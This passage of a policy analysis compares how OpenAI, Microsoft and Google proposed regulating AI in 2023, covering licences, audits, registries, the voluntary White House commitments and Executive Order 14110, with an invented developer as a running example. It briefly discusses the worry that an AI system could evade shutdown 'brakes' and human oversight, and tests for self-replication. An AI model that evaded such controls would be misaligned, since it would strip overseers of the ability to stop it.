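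Altman supported independent audits twice at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, opened by saying that AI companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Blumenthal asked about independent laboratories that would publish scorecards on models, Altman liked the idea and called independent audits very important. In a later exchange with Senator Kennedy, transcribed by Hygo News, Altman proposed specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself. He then said "I would require independent audits", by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

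| Duty | Altman, 16 May | OpenAI's comment, 12 June | Step in the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a licence | Agreed that developers should need one | Supports developing requirements for future models | 2 |
| Answer to a new agency that can revoke it | Agreed | Silent | None |
| Pass set tests before release | Would make them compulsory | Risk assessments "could" be a licence condition | 3 |
| Submit to independent audits | Would require them | Perhaps increasingly valuable, with open questions | 4 |

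The comment is weaker than the testimony on audits. OpenAI discussed them at some length but left open whether they should be required, although Altman, its chief executive, had said he would require them. Its silence about an agency is harder to interpret. NTIA had asked which agency should enforce a federal AI law, which gave OpenAI an obvious place to repeat Altman's answer. But OpenAI was free to skip questions, and it did not withdraw what he had said.

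Altman spoke of licensing both the development and the release of models. OpenAI wrote only of a licence "to create" a model, with duties that would apply before deployment, so officials who had licensed a model's creation might be unable to block its release.

The comment is more specific than Altman's opening statement. It adds registration of training runs and licences for computing providers.

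Some of the contrast comes from the setting. Graham asked short questions that invited a yes, and Altman had a few seconds to qualify his answers. Altman may also have used "independent audits" loosely. He told the senators that OpenAI already engaged outside experts for these before every release, yet the written comment describes red teamers the company recruited itself. An audit in the stricter sense needs stated criteria, and OpenAI told NTIA that choosing them was still "an open area of exploration". The written comment is probably the better guide to what OpenAI was ready to accept, because the company had time to choose its words.

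### Microsoft's reply and its blueprint

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had set out the company's ideas in a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023), on 25 May, nine days after the hearing. The company's reply to NTIA made many of the same proposals. According to CMSWire, Microsoft recommended building on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, regulating each layer of the technology separately, and keeping a registry of high-risk systems that the public could inspect. It also wanted "know your content" rules, so that people can tell when content is AI-generated. The details of these proposals and of the licensing scheme come from the blueprint.

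| Duty | Where the detail comes from | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Build "safety brakes" into AI that controls critical infrastructure | Blueprint | 1 |
| Declare compliance with NIST's framework when selling critical systems to the government | Blueprint; CMSWire reports general support for the framework in the comment | 1, for federal suppliers |
| Hold a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model | Blueprint | 2 |
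| Hold a licence to run a datacentre for such models | Blueprint | 2 |
| Report unusually large uses of computing power | Blueprint | 3 |
| List high-risk systems in a public registry | Both | 3 |
| Label AI-generated content in important settings | Both | 3 |
| Red-team high-risk systems before deployment | Blueprint, as Microsoft's own commitment | 4 |

Microsoft wanted the President to use the government's buying power to spread NIST's framework. An executive order would require companies that sell critical AI systems to federal agencies to declare that they follow it. Critical systems were those that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, which would probably include a program that sorts applications for benefits. Microsoft suggested that a new office at NIST could set the minimum standard, but sellers would vouch for themselves, and Microsoft proposed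 no outside audit to check their declarations.

Microsoft also promised red teaming by testers "independent of the product teams" that built the system, but those testers could still be Microsoft employees. In July Microsoft (2023) pledged red teaming by outside experts for new highly capable models it trained itself.

Regulating by layer means assigning duties according to who controls what. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's program for deciding on loans. Microsoft thought that existing law mostly suffices here. A bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if a machine makes the decision. In Microsoft's view, regulators mainly need staff who understand AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, will have to judge clinical trials in which companies used it. Microsoft agreed with Google on this layer, whose reply to NTIA rejected a central AI agency.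 But Microsoft wanted new law and a new regulator for the two layers underneath, the models and the datacentres.

Microsoft's proposed registry would tell ordinary people, in non-technical language, where high-risk systems are in use and what their operators do to keep them safe. It was based on Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, in which the city explains its own systems. Someone refused a loan, for example, could look up the program that assessed her. The registry would not cover future frontier models. Anthropic wanted a separate kind of registry for those, holding confidential notices of future training runs for officials to read. Microsoft offered to support a public registry but did not say whether listing would be compulsory.

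### How Microsoft's licences would work

Take Larkfield again, the invented developer that wants to train its model Heron on 50,000 chips. If Heron is likely to be a highly capable model, Larkfield would go through roughly these stages under the Microsoft scheme:

1. It finds a licensed datacentre, or builds one and gets a licence for it. The operator has to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps for compliance with export controls.
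2. It notifies the regulator of the training run in advance and obtains a licence to develop the model.
3. It looks for dangerous or unexpected abilities at several checkpoints. Both its own staff and outside experts test Heron before release.
4. It obtains a licence to deploy Heron for permitted uses, again in a licensed datacentre. How tightly the regulator restricts the model depends on the risk that testers found and on how well users and officials can handle what remains.
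5. It monitors Heron after release. The datacentre's operator helps protect the model from thieves and, for sensitive uses, may have to check who the customers are.

Microsoft offered these as examples of what a licence might require, not as a draft law, but they include details that OpenAI left open. Under them, Larkfield would need permission before training and again before release, and outside testers would be involved.

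The government could enforce these rules through datacentres. Microsoft borrowed the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are and look out for suspicious payments. If Larkfield rented 50,000 chips for a large training run without a licence, the datacentre operator would notice how much computing power it was using, even if Larkfield hid its plans, and might have to report it.

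To decide which models need a licence, Microsoft would start with a computing threshold and replace it "in short order" with one based on what models can do. It gave no figure. Like Anthropic, it regarded compute as an imperfect measure of capability. Its proposal also had the same difficulty as Anthropic's, because a developer has to announce a training run before anyone can test the model's abilities.

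If the law confines the use of a highly capable model to licensed datacentres, its developer cannot publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model elsewhere. The blueprint gives this consequence little attention. Microsoft did not propose a ban on publishing weights, but it noted that they are trivially easy to move across borders and gave this as a reason for countries to cooperate. It still favoured such cooperation five months later. The summary in *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, records its support for a coordinated global licensing regime.

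Microsoft proposed separate rules for AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Developers would have to build in a brake, so that the system could detect its own unintended behaviour and be switched off. The grid operator would test the brake regularly, and the licensed datacentre would have a second brake in case the first failed. This requirement would depend on what a system does, so it could apply to a less capable model that controls a dam.

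Microsoft itself raised the worry that a sufficiently clever system would get around both brakes. It answered that ARC had tested GPT-4 and Claude and found that neither could yet evade human oversight. Findings about old models are a weak answer to a worry about future ones. Microsoft also called the testing "rigorous", although ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4. To its credit, Microsoft still concluded that more research and new rules were necessary.

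### Is existing law enough?

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a market-oriented research centre, told NTIA that the agency's request for comment did not sufficiently recognise the accountability that already exists in society. Several state think tanks and the scholar John Villasenor also signed the comment. The centre argued that NTIA should first acknowledge the market-based checks on companies, then identify lasting market failures, "if any", and only then act. It was writing about the inquiry as a whole, but its argument applies especially to licences, which are among the most restrictive measures a government can take short of a ban.

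At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. According to the Senate record, she told Senator Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, but she said some tools might need a licence.

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed with much of this, and both expected existing law to govern AI in fields such as medicine and lending. They disagreed with the critics about models that might be dangerous before anyone uses them for a particular purpose. If Heron can write working cyberattacks, no crime occurs until someone launches one, and by then a thief may have the weights. Banking and medicine regulators would have had no reason to examine Heron before that.

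The critics' strongest reply is liability. If Larkfield had to pay for the damage, it would have a reason to test Heron properly even without a licence. But in 2023 it was unclear whether it would have to pay. Graham asked Altman whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company. Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise, but added that companies needed clear responsibility. OpenAI's comment does not discuss liability. Congress could have clarified liability law without creating a licence, and for most harms this would have been the smaller and better step. Liability works badly for a catastrophe, though, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

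So the case for licences depends on how likely such a catastrophe is. OpenAI wrote only that future models "may" be that dangerous. The critics could reasonably answer that this possibility justifies registration, which gives officials advance notice of new models, but does not yet justify requiring permits.

### Delay, and the comparison with aircraft and drugs

A developer with a finished model loses money every week it waits for a licence. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft proposed a deadline for the regulator's decision or said what would happen if the regulator missed one. Senator Dick Durbin, who was sympathetic to regulation, doubted at the hearing that the government could respond quickly and with enough expertise.

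How long a licence would delay a model's release depends on when the review begins. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it. A regulator that followed that work from the start might have added a few weeks, while one that began its review at the end might have added another six months. Microsoft's plan for several checkpoints and a steady flow of information to the regulator is closer to the first arrangement, provided that the regulator has enough staff to keep up.

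OpenAI defended licences by pointing to other risky fields that have them: air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Microsoft added telecommunications networks. These precedents show that an industry can make useful products under licences, but not that a regulator could have run such a system for AI in 2023. Drug regulators have trial results, and aircraft regulators have decades of crashes and engineering tests to draw on. For frontier models, OpenAI was still building the tests for dangerous capabilities. Without good tests, a regulator has to refuse nearly every model, approve nearly every model, or trust the developer.

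The precedents would support starting with a more modest licence that covered what inspectors already knew how to check, such as whether a datacentre is secure against burglars and hackers, while research on model tests continued. Microsoft's datacentre licence comes close to this.

The companies later put more weight on speed. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman and Smith joined other executives in urging a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman stressed the importance of American AI not being "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. This does not strictly contradict his earlier support for licences, since he could say that a well-designed licence is not ill-considered. But the industry's support for licences was much weaker than it had been in 2023.

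### Would licences protect the companies that asked for them?

The most damaging charge is that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a licence because they could get one and their future rivals could not. The two companies were not independent of each other, since Microsoft owned the Iowa datacentre it had built exclusively for OpenAI. Under its own proposed scheme, Microsoft would also have been well placed to sell licensed computing power to everyone else. It offered to help governments define the threshold and requirements for a licence. Governments did need that expertise, but a company that helps write the requirements has an advantage in meeting them.

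OpenAI's motive is less obvious than the charge suggests, though. IBM and Google were also large, established companies that could have afforded the lawyers, yet IBM opposed a new agency at the hearing and Google rejected a central one in its comment. People with no wish to help OpenAI also supported much the same institution as it did. Gary Marcus, a scientist who accused the big technology companies of asking the public to trust them, agreed with Graham that an agency should oversee AI tools.

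Both companies responded to this criticism by saying that licensing should be narrow in scope. OpenAI wanted rules for highly capable models that would still let "all actors" compete and innovate. Microsoft said it wanted licences required only for the few most advanced models. Altman told the senators that oversight should concentrate on the small number of companies able to train such models, including OpenAI and Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023).

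Requiring licences only for the most capable models protects most small companies. Suppose that getting a licence costs $5 million. A start-up that trains a $2 million model to read X-rays would probably give up if it needed one, because the fee would be two and a half times its training bill. With the narrow scope it pays nothing, and neither does a firm that builds its product on someone else's model. For a company that spends $100 million on a frontier model, the fee adds 5%, which is annoying but unlikely to stop it.

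Requiring licences only for the most capable models does little to help the competitor OpenAI would have most reason to fear, a well-funded newcomer about to match it. Such a company would need a licence by definition. It could pay for one if it could pay for a frontier training run, so the bigger obstacle is the discretion officials have over its application. An official may judge its unfamiliar safety methods by the standards of the established laboratories, or take nine months to decide while those laboratories go on selling models they released before the law began. If the newcomer's business depends on publishing weights, Microsoft's datacentre rule could exclude it altogether, however safe its model is.

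If Epoch AI's projections are right, a fixed computing threshold would gradually extend a licence meant for three or four companies to ordinary ones. OpenAI's rising threshold would avoid this. It would even favour newcomers, since a company catching up with a model already shown to be safe would need no licence. This is the best answer to the charge in either document, but OpenAI mentioned it in only half a sentence and did not present it as an answer.

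A legislature could have dealt with much of the remaining problem by setting a time limit for decisions, publishing the criteria, and requiring companies already at the frontier to apply on the same day as everyone else. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for none of these measures. The last would have hurt them most, because OpenAI's proposal covered only future generations of models, which let GPT-4 stay on the market without a licence.

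## Google and other developers: existing regulators instead of a new agency

In the comment it filed with DeepMind, its AI laboratory, Google asked the government to leave AI to the agencies that already oversee banks, hospitals and other industries, rather than create the new AI regulator that OpenAI and Microsoft supported. NIST would advise those agencies. This works fairly well for an AI system with one clear use, such as deciding on loans, but less well for the general-purpose model it may run on, because no agency would be responsible for testing that model before release.

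### NIST as the hub

Google called its plan a "hub-and-spoke" approach, with NIST as the hub and each industry's regulators as the spokes. Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, an opinion piece that favoured the plan, quotes Google's argument that regulators with experience in finance or health care would handle AI in those fields better than a new agency writing "upstream rules". Such rules apply to the technology itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

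In Google's hub-and-spoke proposal, only the spokes, the existing industry regulators, could enforce rules. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, which relays a Washington Post story, describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency that would give the others technical guidance on managing AI risks. NIST might recommend a way to measure a system's error rate, but only an industry's own regulator could punish a company for a high one. Google wanted those regulators to use their existing powers and explain, where necessary, how those powers apply to AI.

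This plan had the advantage of speed, because existing regulators could start at once, while Congress would have had to create the agency OpenAI proposed. Some regulators had already started. On 25 April 2023, two weeks after NTIA launched its inquiry, four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued a joint statement promising to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's account of the inquiry, lists several other agencies that were examining AI in their own fields.

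Google's plan also had supporters outside industry. In a CNBC story reposted by Newsio, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said she wanted existing agencies to keep their jurisdiction "and assert it". But she also thought that nobody should deploy an AI system without some kind of certification, and that the certification process should depend on what the system is for. Google was more guarded. According to Search Engine Journal, it agreed that audits, assessments and certificates could provide assurance but said they were hard to carry out because so many things affect a system's risks.

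### A loan application under Google's plan

Reason gave loan approvals as an example of a decision best left to financial regulators. Suppose that Harrow, an invented bank, wants an AI system to help it decide on personal loans, and builds the system on Heron, the general-purpose model from the invented developer Larkfield. Google's plan might then work like this:

1. NIST publishes guidance on measuring a lending system's errors and comparing how it treats different groups.
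2. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains how the guidance fits the lending law it already enforces. It had issued a circular in May 2022 on credit decisions that lenders make with complex algorithms, which dealt with the notices they owe to people they refuse.
3. Harrow documents its system.
4. An independent assessor examines the system, because a loan decision can seriously affect someone's life. She might submit 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's neighbourhood, and count how often the two answers differ.
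5. If she finds unlawful discrimination and Harrow does not correct it, the Bureau takes action against the bank.

Torres reported in a press account, *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, that Google suggested companies deploying high-risk systems should provide documentation and undergo independent risk assessments.

Google had some useful ideas about what people should be told. Goodman quotes it as recommending a summary of a system's general logic. Google also thought it good practice to name the inputs that usually influence the result most, and any inputs, such as gender or race, that a reader might have expected but the developer left out. Harrow's applicants would learn something about the system from this, but not whether it is fair. A system that isn't given an applicant's race may still use the neighbourhood as a proxy for it, so the assessor's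 paired applications would be better evidence of fairness than the bank's description.

Google also wanted policymakers to recognise that imperfect AI systems can still improve services, cut costs and reach more people. For Harrow, this means comparing the system with a human loan officer instead of with perfection. That is sensible, but comparing overall error rates can hide harm to a minority. Suppose the officer wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants in every group, while the system wrongly refuses 6% of a majority that makes up four-fifths of these applicants and 21% of everyone else. The system's overall rate is lower, at 9%, but the minority is much worse off. Google asked for agreed metrics and benchmarks, and whoever chose them would largely decide whether Harrow's system passed.

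### Who tests the model underneath?

Harrow's assessor has tested loan decisions but not whether Heron can write cyberattacks, because the bank does not use it for that and the Bureau has no obvious reason to make her test it. The same goes for a hospital that uses Heron to summarise patients' notes. If 40 banks and 60 hospitals build on Heron, assessors could examine it a hundred times without testing for the abilities that worried Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST could publish an excellent test for those abilities, but Larkfield would not have to use it.

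ARC, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 and Claude, told NTIA that looking for dangerous behaviour only within a system's intended use is not enough. It wanted full red teaming, with the ability to fine-tune the model. A sector regulator's assessment is nearly always tied to an intended use, so even a careful one would miss the behaviour ARC was looking for. The Future Society, another nonprofit, feared that without cross-sector rules, developers of general-purpose systems would race to the bottom on safety. Goodman accepted that these models carry cross-sector risks and that some sector regulators lacked the expertise to deal with AI.

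Ordinary faults can also go unnoticed. Larkfield might update Heron and change how it reads an applicant's job history. Harrow's assessment would then describe a system the bank no longer uses. The consulting firm Resolution Economics told NTIA that a system should be audited whenever its algorithm gets a major update. Harrow can arrange an audit only if Larkfield tells it about the update.

Google's plan could close part of the gap through rules on the AI that regulated firms buy. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, supported a flexible approach to the risks of AI that financial firms buy from others, with regulators adding requirements where needed, and cited New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies as a model. A regulator could, for instance, bar Harrow from using Heron until Larkfield hands over its test results. This would probably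 work for accuracy and bias, which matter to the bank. It would do less to address dangers to people who have no dealings with the bank, and a small bank may not have enough bargaining power to get answers from a large developer.

Purchasing rules also don't cover people who use a chatbot directly rather than through a bank or hospital. The FTC could still act if Larkfield made false claims about Heron, but Larkfield could avoid that by making no claims about cyberattacks.

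A more direct solution would be to give the hub some power. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago proposed a "meta-agency" that would write baseline safety rules for AI and lend its experts to existing regulators. Harrow would still answer to the Bureau for its loans, while Larkfield would answer to the meta-agency for Heron. Microsoft proposed a similar division.

Google may have been more open to a new regulator than its comment suggests. Newsio reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the Washington Post he was "not opposed" to a new regulator to oversee the licensing of large language models. He added that the government should look at the technology more broadly and that NIST was already well placed to lead. This was a weak commitment, made to a newspaper rather than to NTIA, but it suggests that Google mainly objected to having one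 department for all of AI.

Google's plan also suited its business. A developer that sells models to banks benefits if the banks have to pay for the assessment. Google used AI in its own products too, and Torres reports that it did not want new rules to hinder Search, Gmail, Maps or Translate. The worry was reasonable, because a careless definition of AI could subject a spam filter to rules written for chatbots.

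There is a good argument for regulating deployers that does not depend on any company's business interests. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that the companies operating an algorithm make the most important decisions about its effects on society. This is true of loans, since Heron could be harmless in a recipe app and harmful at Harrow, but much less true of an ability to write cyberattacks. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wrote in August 2023 that developers are best placed to assess what a model can do, and deployers, given the right information, to assess a specific use. Under that division, the duties that Torres reports would cover only the deployer's part.

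### Did Google ask for testing before release?

The evidence shows that Google favoured outside evaluation in some form, but not that it asked for a law requiring developers to evaluate or red-team frontier models before release.

The best evidence for a stronger reading of Google's comment is *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, a table by Wei, Moulange and colleagues of what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had publicly supported. They spent nine hours on it. One row describes a mandate for independent evaluation of models before public release, and they marked all three companies as supporters, citing the NTIA comment for Google. Taken at face value, this would put Google on step 1 of the five-step scale.

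The other entries make that doubtful. Wei and colleagues said they would note where a proposal might need a new law. They did so for Anthropic's red teaming, recording that Anthropic wanted it mandated, but for Google's they cited only the voluntary White House commitment of July 2023. In the row on independent evaluation, their other evidence for Google includes a case study of facial recognition, which is a particular application rather than a frontier model. They also recorded that Google supported internal reviews before training, while OpenAI supported independent ones.

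Goodman lists Anthropic, for its proposal on red teaming, among the commenters who wanted compulsory accountability measures, and OpenAI among those who thought voluntary commitments were enough. Google is in neither group. Goodman gives only examples, so Google's absence proves little, but a clear request from Google for compulsory testing would have been an obvious example to include.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google wanted accountability work to focus on key risk factors and on the most likely ways that AI could significantly affect society. By that measure, biased lending would rank above a model that helps someone attack a power grid, because the attack is less likely, even though it could do far more damage.

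The table places each item on the scale. Google's placements are less certain than those of the other three companies because they rely on a journalist's paraphrase, which can make the wording stronger or weaker than the original.

| Duty | What Google reportedly said | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Document high-risk systems | Suggested for deployers (Torres) | 3 |
| Undergo independent risk assessments | Suggested for deployers of high-risk systems (Torres) | 3 |
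| Publish model cards and data cards | Recommended them and published its own (Goodman) | 4 |
| Explain a system's logic and main inputs | Recommended, partly as good practice (Goodman) | 4 |
| Follow technical standards | Wanted them developed by consensus (Search Engine Journal) | 4 |
| Obey upstream rules from a new AI agency | Preferred existing regulators (Reason) | 5 |
| Hold a licence for a large language model | Walker "not opposed" to a licensing regulator, in an interview (Newsio) | None |
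| Evaluate or red-team frontier models before release | Supported evaluation, but no clear request for a law (Wei and colleagues) | None |

The entry on standards fits what DeepMind had told NIST a year earlier. In *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*, a letter about NIST's risk framework, DeepMind supported "flexible and voluntary" standards.

Google's own documentation shows the trouble with letting companies decide what to disclose. Google published a model card for PaLM 2, the model behind its chatbot Bard. Goodman found that the card covered intended uses and known limits but gave little detail about the training data, and that Google had published no such document for Bard itself. A bank considering building on PaLM 2 would have had trouble judging whether the training data suited its customers. Google did say that regulators and other expert reviewers should get further technical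 information "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when that is.

### The legal barriers

Google also urged policymakers to remove legal barriers to accountability work. Torres does not name the barriers, but they may have included problems that other commenters raised. Several commenters wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who risk being sued over copyright or breach of contract when they collect data to test a system. Wei and colleagues report that Anthropic wanted clearer antitrust law, and they list this request under cooperation between AI companies on safety.

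Privacy law could be another. To test Harrow's system for discrimination, an assessor may need personal data about applicants, which the bank may have good reasons not to share. Goodman cites Google among the commenters who thought a federal privacy law necessary or important for accountable AI. Google also warned that collecting less data can make a system less accurate and that openness can weaken security. These conflicts are real, but the bank could also use them as excuses, so it matters whether the bank or its regulator settles them.

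### Other developers

Companies and trade associations wrote about 84 (roughly 48%) of the approximately 175 comments from organisations. Several of the companies made their own AI models, and Goodman cites these developers mostly on documentation and who should provide it. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only model developers among her examples for and against compulsory accountability, so those examples do not show where the companies below stood on compulsory testing.

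Salesforce, which sells business software, came closest to addressing whether existing regulators or a new agency should oversee AI. According to Torres, it used its 11-page comment to ask for stricter obligations for high-risk uses and lighter ones for the rest. It also wanted chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine, and a human to step in on significant decisions. It recommended impact assessments to counter bias in hiring. It told NTIA that standard definitions and methods would make audits more consistent, and that regulators would need these standards before relying on outside certificates. Like Google, Salesforce accepted sector-specific rules, but it put more weight on consistency across sectors.

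IBM thought any AI product should come with information about the system as standard, but a duty to provide that information would not require anyone to test the system.

Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, recommended documentation written for a model's prospective users. BLOOMZ, a language model on its site from the BigScience project, shows how much a developer can disclose. It came with a short model card, a separate card listing the sources of its training data, and a technical paper on how the team fine-tuned it. Stability AI, which makes image generators, also published documentation voluntarily.

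Databricks, a data and AI software company, wanted deployers to bear any obligation to tell people how an AI tool works, since deployers are the ones who expose people to the tool. This resembles Google's approach and has the same weakness, because a deployer cannot explain what the developer has not told it.

Generally Intelligent, a small AI research company, was more sceptical of disclosure. It warned NTIA that a disclosure requirement can be a "decoy" if companies face no consequences for bad disclosures. Under Google's plan, the Bureau could punish Harrow if its system broke lending law, but nobody could punish Larkfield for publishing a poor model card.

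## From comments to voluntary commitments and an executive order

On 21 July 2023, 39 days after NTIA's comment deadline, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on testing, security and disclosure. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require some developers to report on their models. Neither document required a licence or set a test that a model had to pass before release. In the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules that included such tests.

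### The July commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three of these overlap most with the developers' comments to NTIA.

The companies promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases of new models. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination. They would draw on "independent domain experts", but the text does not specify who chooses the experts, how long they have for testing, or what a company must do if they find something alarming. Strictly speaking, the companies committed to developing a testing regime, because they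 regarded model evaluation as unfinished science.

The promise on information sharing is even looser. The companies said they would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and would set up or join a forum for this.

Public reporting is the most concrete of the three. With each significant new release, a company would publish its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if it judged that publishing them would be irresponsible. OpenAI already published system cards, and Anthropic had promised NTIA that it would publish model cards with all its future releases, so the commitment required little change from either company.

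Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. Like OpenAI's proposed licence, they therefore did not cover GPT-4. A company that released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 would not have to red-team it or report on it under the commitments.

The commitments named no inspector and set no penalty for breaking them. An Associated Press story published by Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023), called them "safety rules" in its headline, which overstated their force. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. A law firm's note on JD Supra, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*,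 predicted that binding requirements would take time and described the commitments as providing some accountability in the meantime. The FTC could perhaps have treated a plainly false promise as deception, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to "work toward" something.

Eight more companies signed up on 12 September, among them IBM, Salesforce and Stability AI, which had also commented to NTIA. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge to government action.

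### What Microsoft meant by "independent"

Microsoft (2023) released its own, longer list of commitments that July, which described using red teamers "independent of the product teams" as a best practice from financial services.

Microsoft meant to use its own employees. In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, written that October for the British government's AI Safety Summit, it said that its AI Red Team would test all its high-risk generative AI products. It had formed the team in 2018 and described it as independent of the groups that build models and products. Having no product of their own to ship gives the testers some independence, but they work for the same company as the people who do, and that company decides what happens to their findings.

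Microsoft's promise to use outside testers excluded the OpenAI models it sold through its cloud service. For those, it would refer customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI made available. Microsoft had therefore promised no outside testing of its own for Bing Chat, its best-known AI product, which ran on GPT-4. In October it was still building its capacity to organise outside tests.

OpenAI had made a similar distinction in June, when it told NTIA that one part of an organisation could independently test a model another part had built. The White House commitments included both internal and external red teaming, so an in-house team could satisfy only the internal part. A reader who sees "independent experts" in a company's summary still has to check whether they are internal or external.

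Microsoft promised to attest in its contracts with customers that it followed NIST's risk framework. This promise may have had more legal force than the White House text, because a customer who could prove the attestation false might have a claim for breach of contract. But Microsoft would still be attesting to its own compliance, and the framework leaves a company a lot of room to decide what following it means.

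### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices and research. Microsoft had named the other three as partners in its July paper. The four companies were to draft recommended standards for evaluating large-scale risks, make them clear enough for third parties to check, and update the White House at the end of the year.

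These four developers had also written the replies to NTIA that dealt most directly with frontier models. Anthropic had wanted clearer antitrust law for roughly the kind of cooperation the forum provided.

Confino (2023) reported in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the forum prompted concern that the companies would have undue influence over future rules. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who wrote a book on lobbying, told him that regulators would always know less than the people who built the systems. But Fagan held policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence, since they write the rules. According to Microsoft's statement in AGORA, the forum had shared case studies on red teaming by October, and its members were working on guidance for disclosing dangerous capabilities.

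### Who had to report under the executive order

Executive Order 14110 was much broader than the July commitments. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. The order's duties on frontier developers take up about a page in the Federal Register (2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose them.

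They applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task was helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

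Applying that definition required testing the model, so the order also set interim cutoffs for training compute, which the Commerce Department could later replace. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Anthropic had suggested to NTIA. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the cutoff was 10^23.

A company above the cutoff had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

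- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the models' weights, and how it guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to meet safety objectives

Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The interim rule covered clusters housed in a single datacentre, with fast connections between the machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second.

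Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, needs about 1.7 × 10^26 operations to train its model Heron, so it would have to report the model. If each of its 50,000 chips can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the cluster can do at most 5 × 10^19, which is half the cutoff, so Larkfield would not have to report the cluster. It would presumably have to report Heron before training, because the duty covered planned activities, but the order did not say how far in advance.

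Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison for its executives made the duty to report much firmer than anything in the July commitments. The duty lasted until the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

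### Reporting a test, running it and passing it

The order required less testing than a quick reading suggests. Three different rules could apply to Heron:

1. Larkfield must give the government the results of any tests it runs.
2. Larkfield must run certain tests.
3. Heron must pass those tests before Larkfield releases it.

The order clearly required developers to report test results, but it did not clearly require them to run tests. Until NIST published its guidance on red teaming, a developer had to hand over the results of any tests it "has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. A developer that had run no such tests had no results to hand over, so one that looked hard for dangers could end up with more to report.

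NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. After that, developers had to report how their models performed in testing based on it. This probably did not oblige them to run the tests, because the Federal Register text describes the guidance as a way "to enable" developers to test, and a duty to test would normally be more explicit. One could argue that the reporting requirement implied such a duty, since a company cannot report the results of tests it never ran.

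The order did not include the third rule. Suppose Larkfield's testers found that Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Larkfield would have to report the result and any measures it had taken in response. It could then release Heron the same day without violating the order, although officials would at least know about the danger beforehand and could try to dissuade the company. The order also did not require outside testers. It defined red teaming as structured testing, most often by dedicated teams, and Larkfield's own staff would qualify.

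### The June proposals, item by item

| Duty | What developers told NTIA in June | July commitments | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
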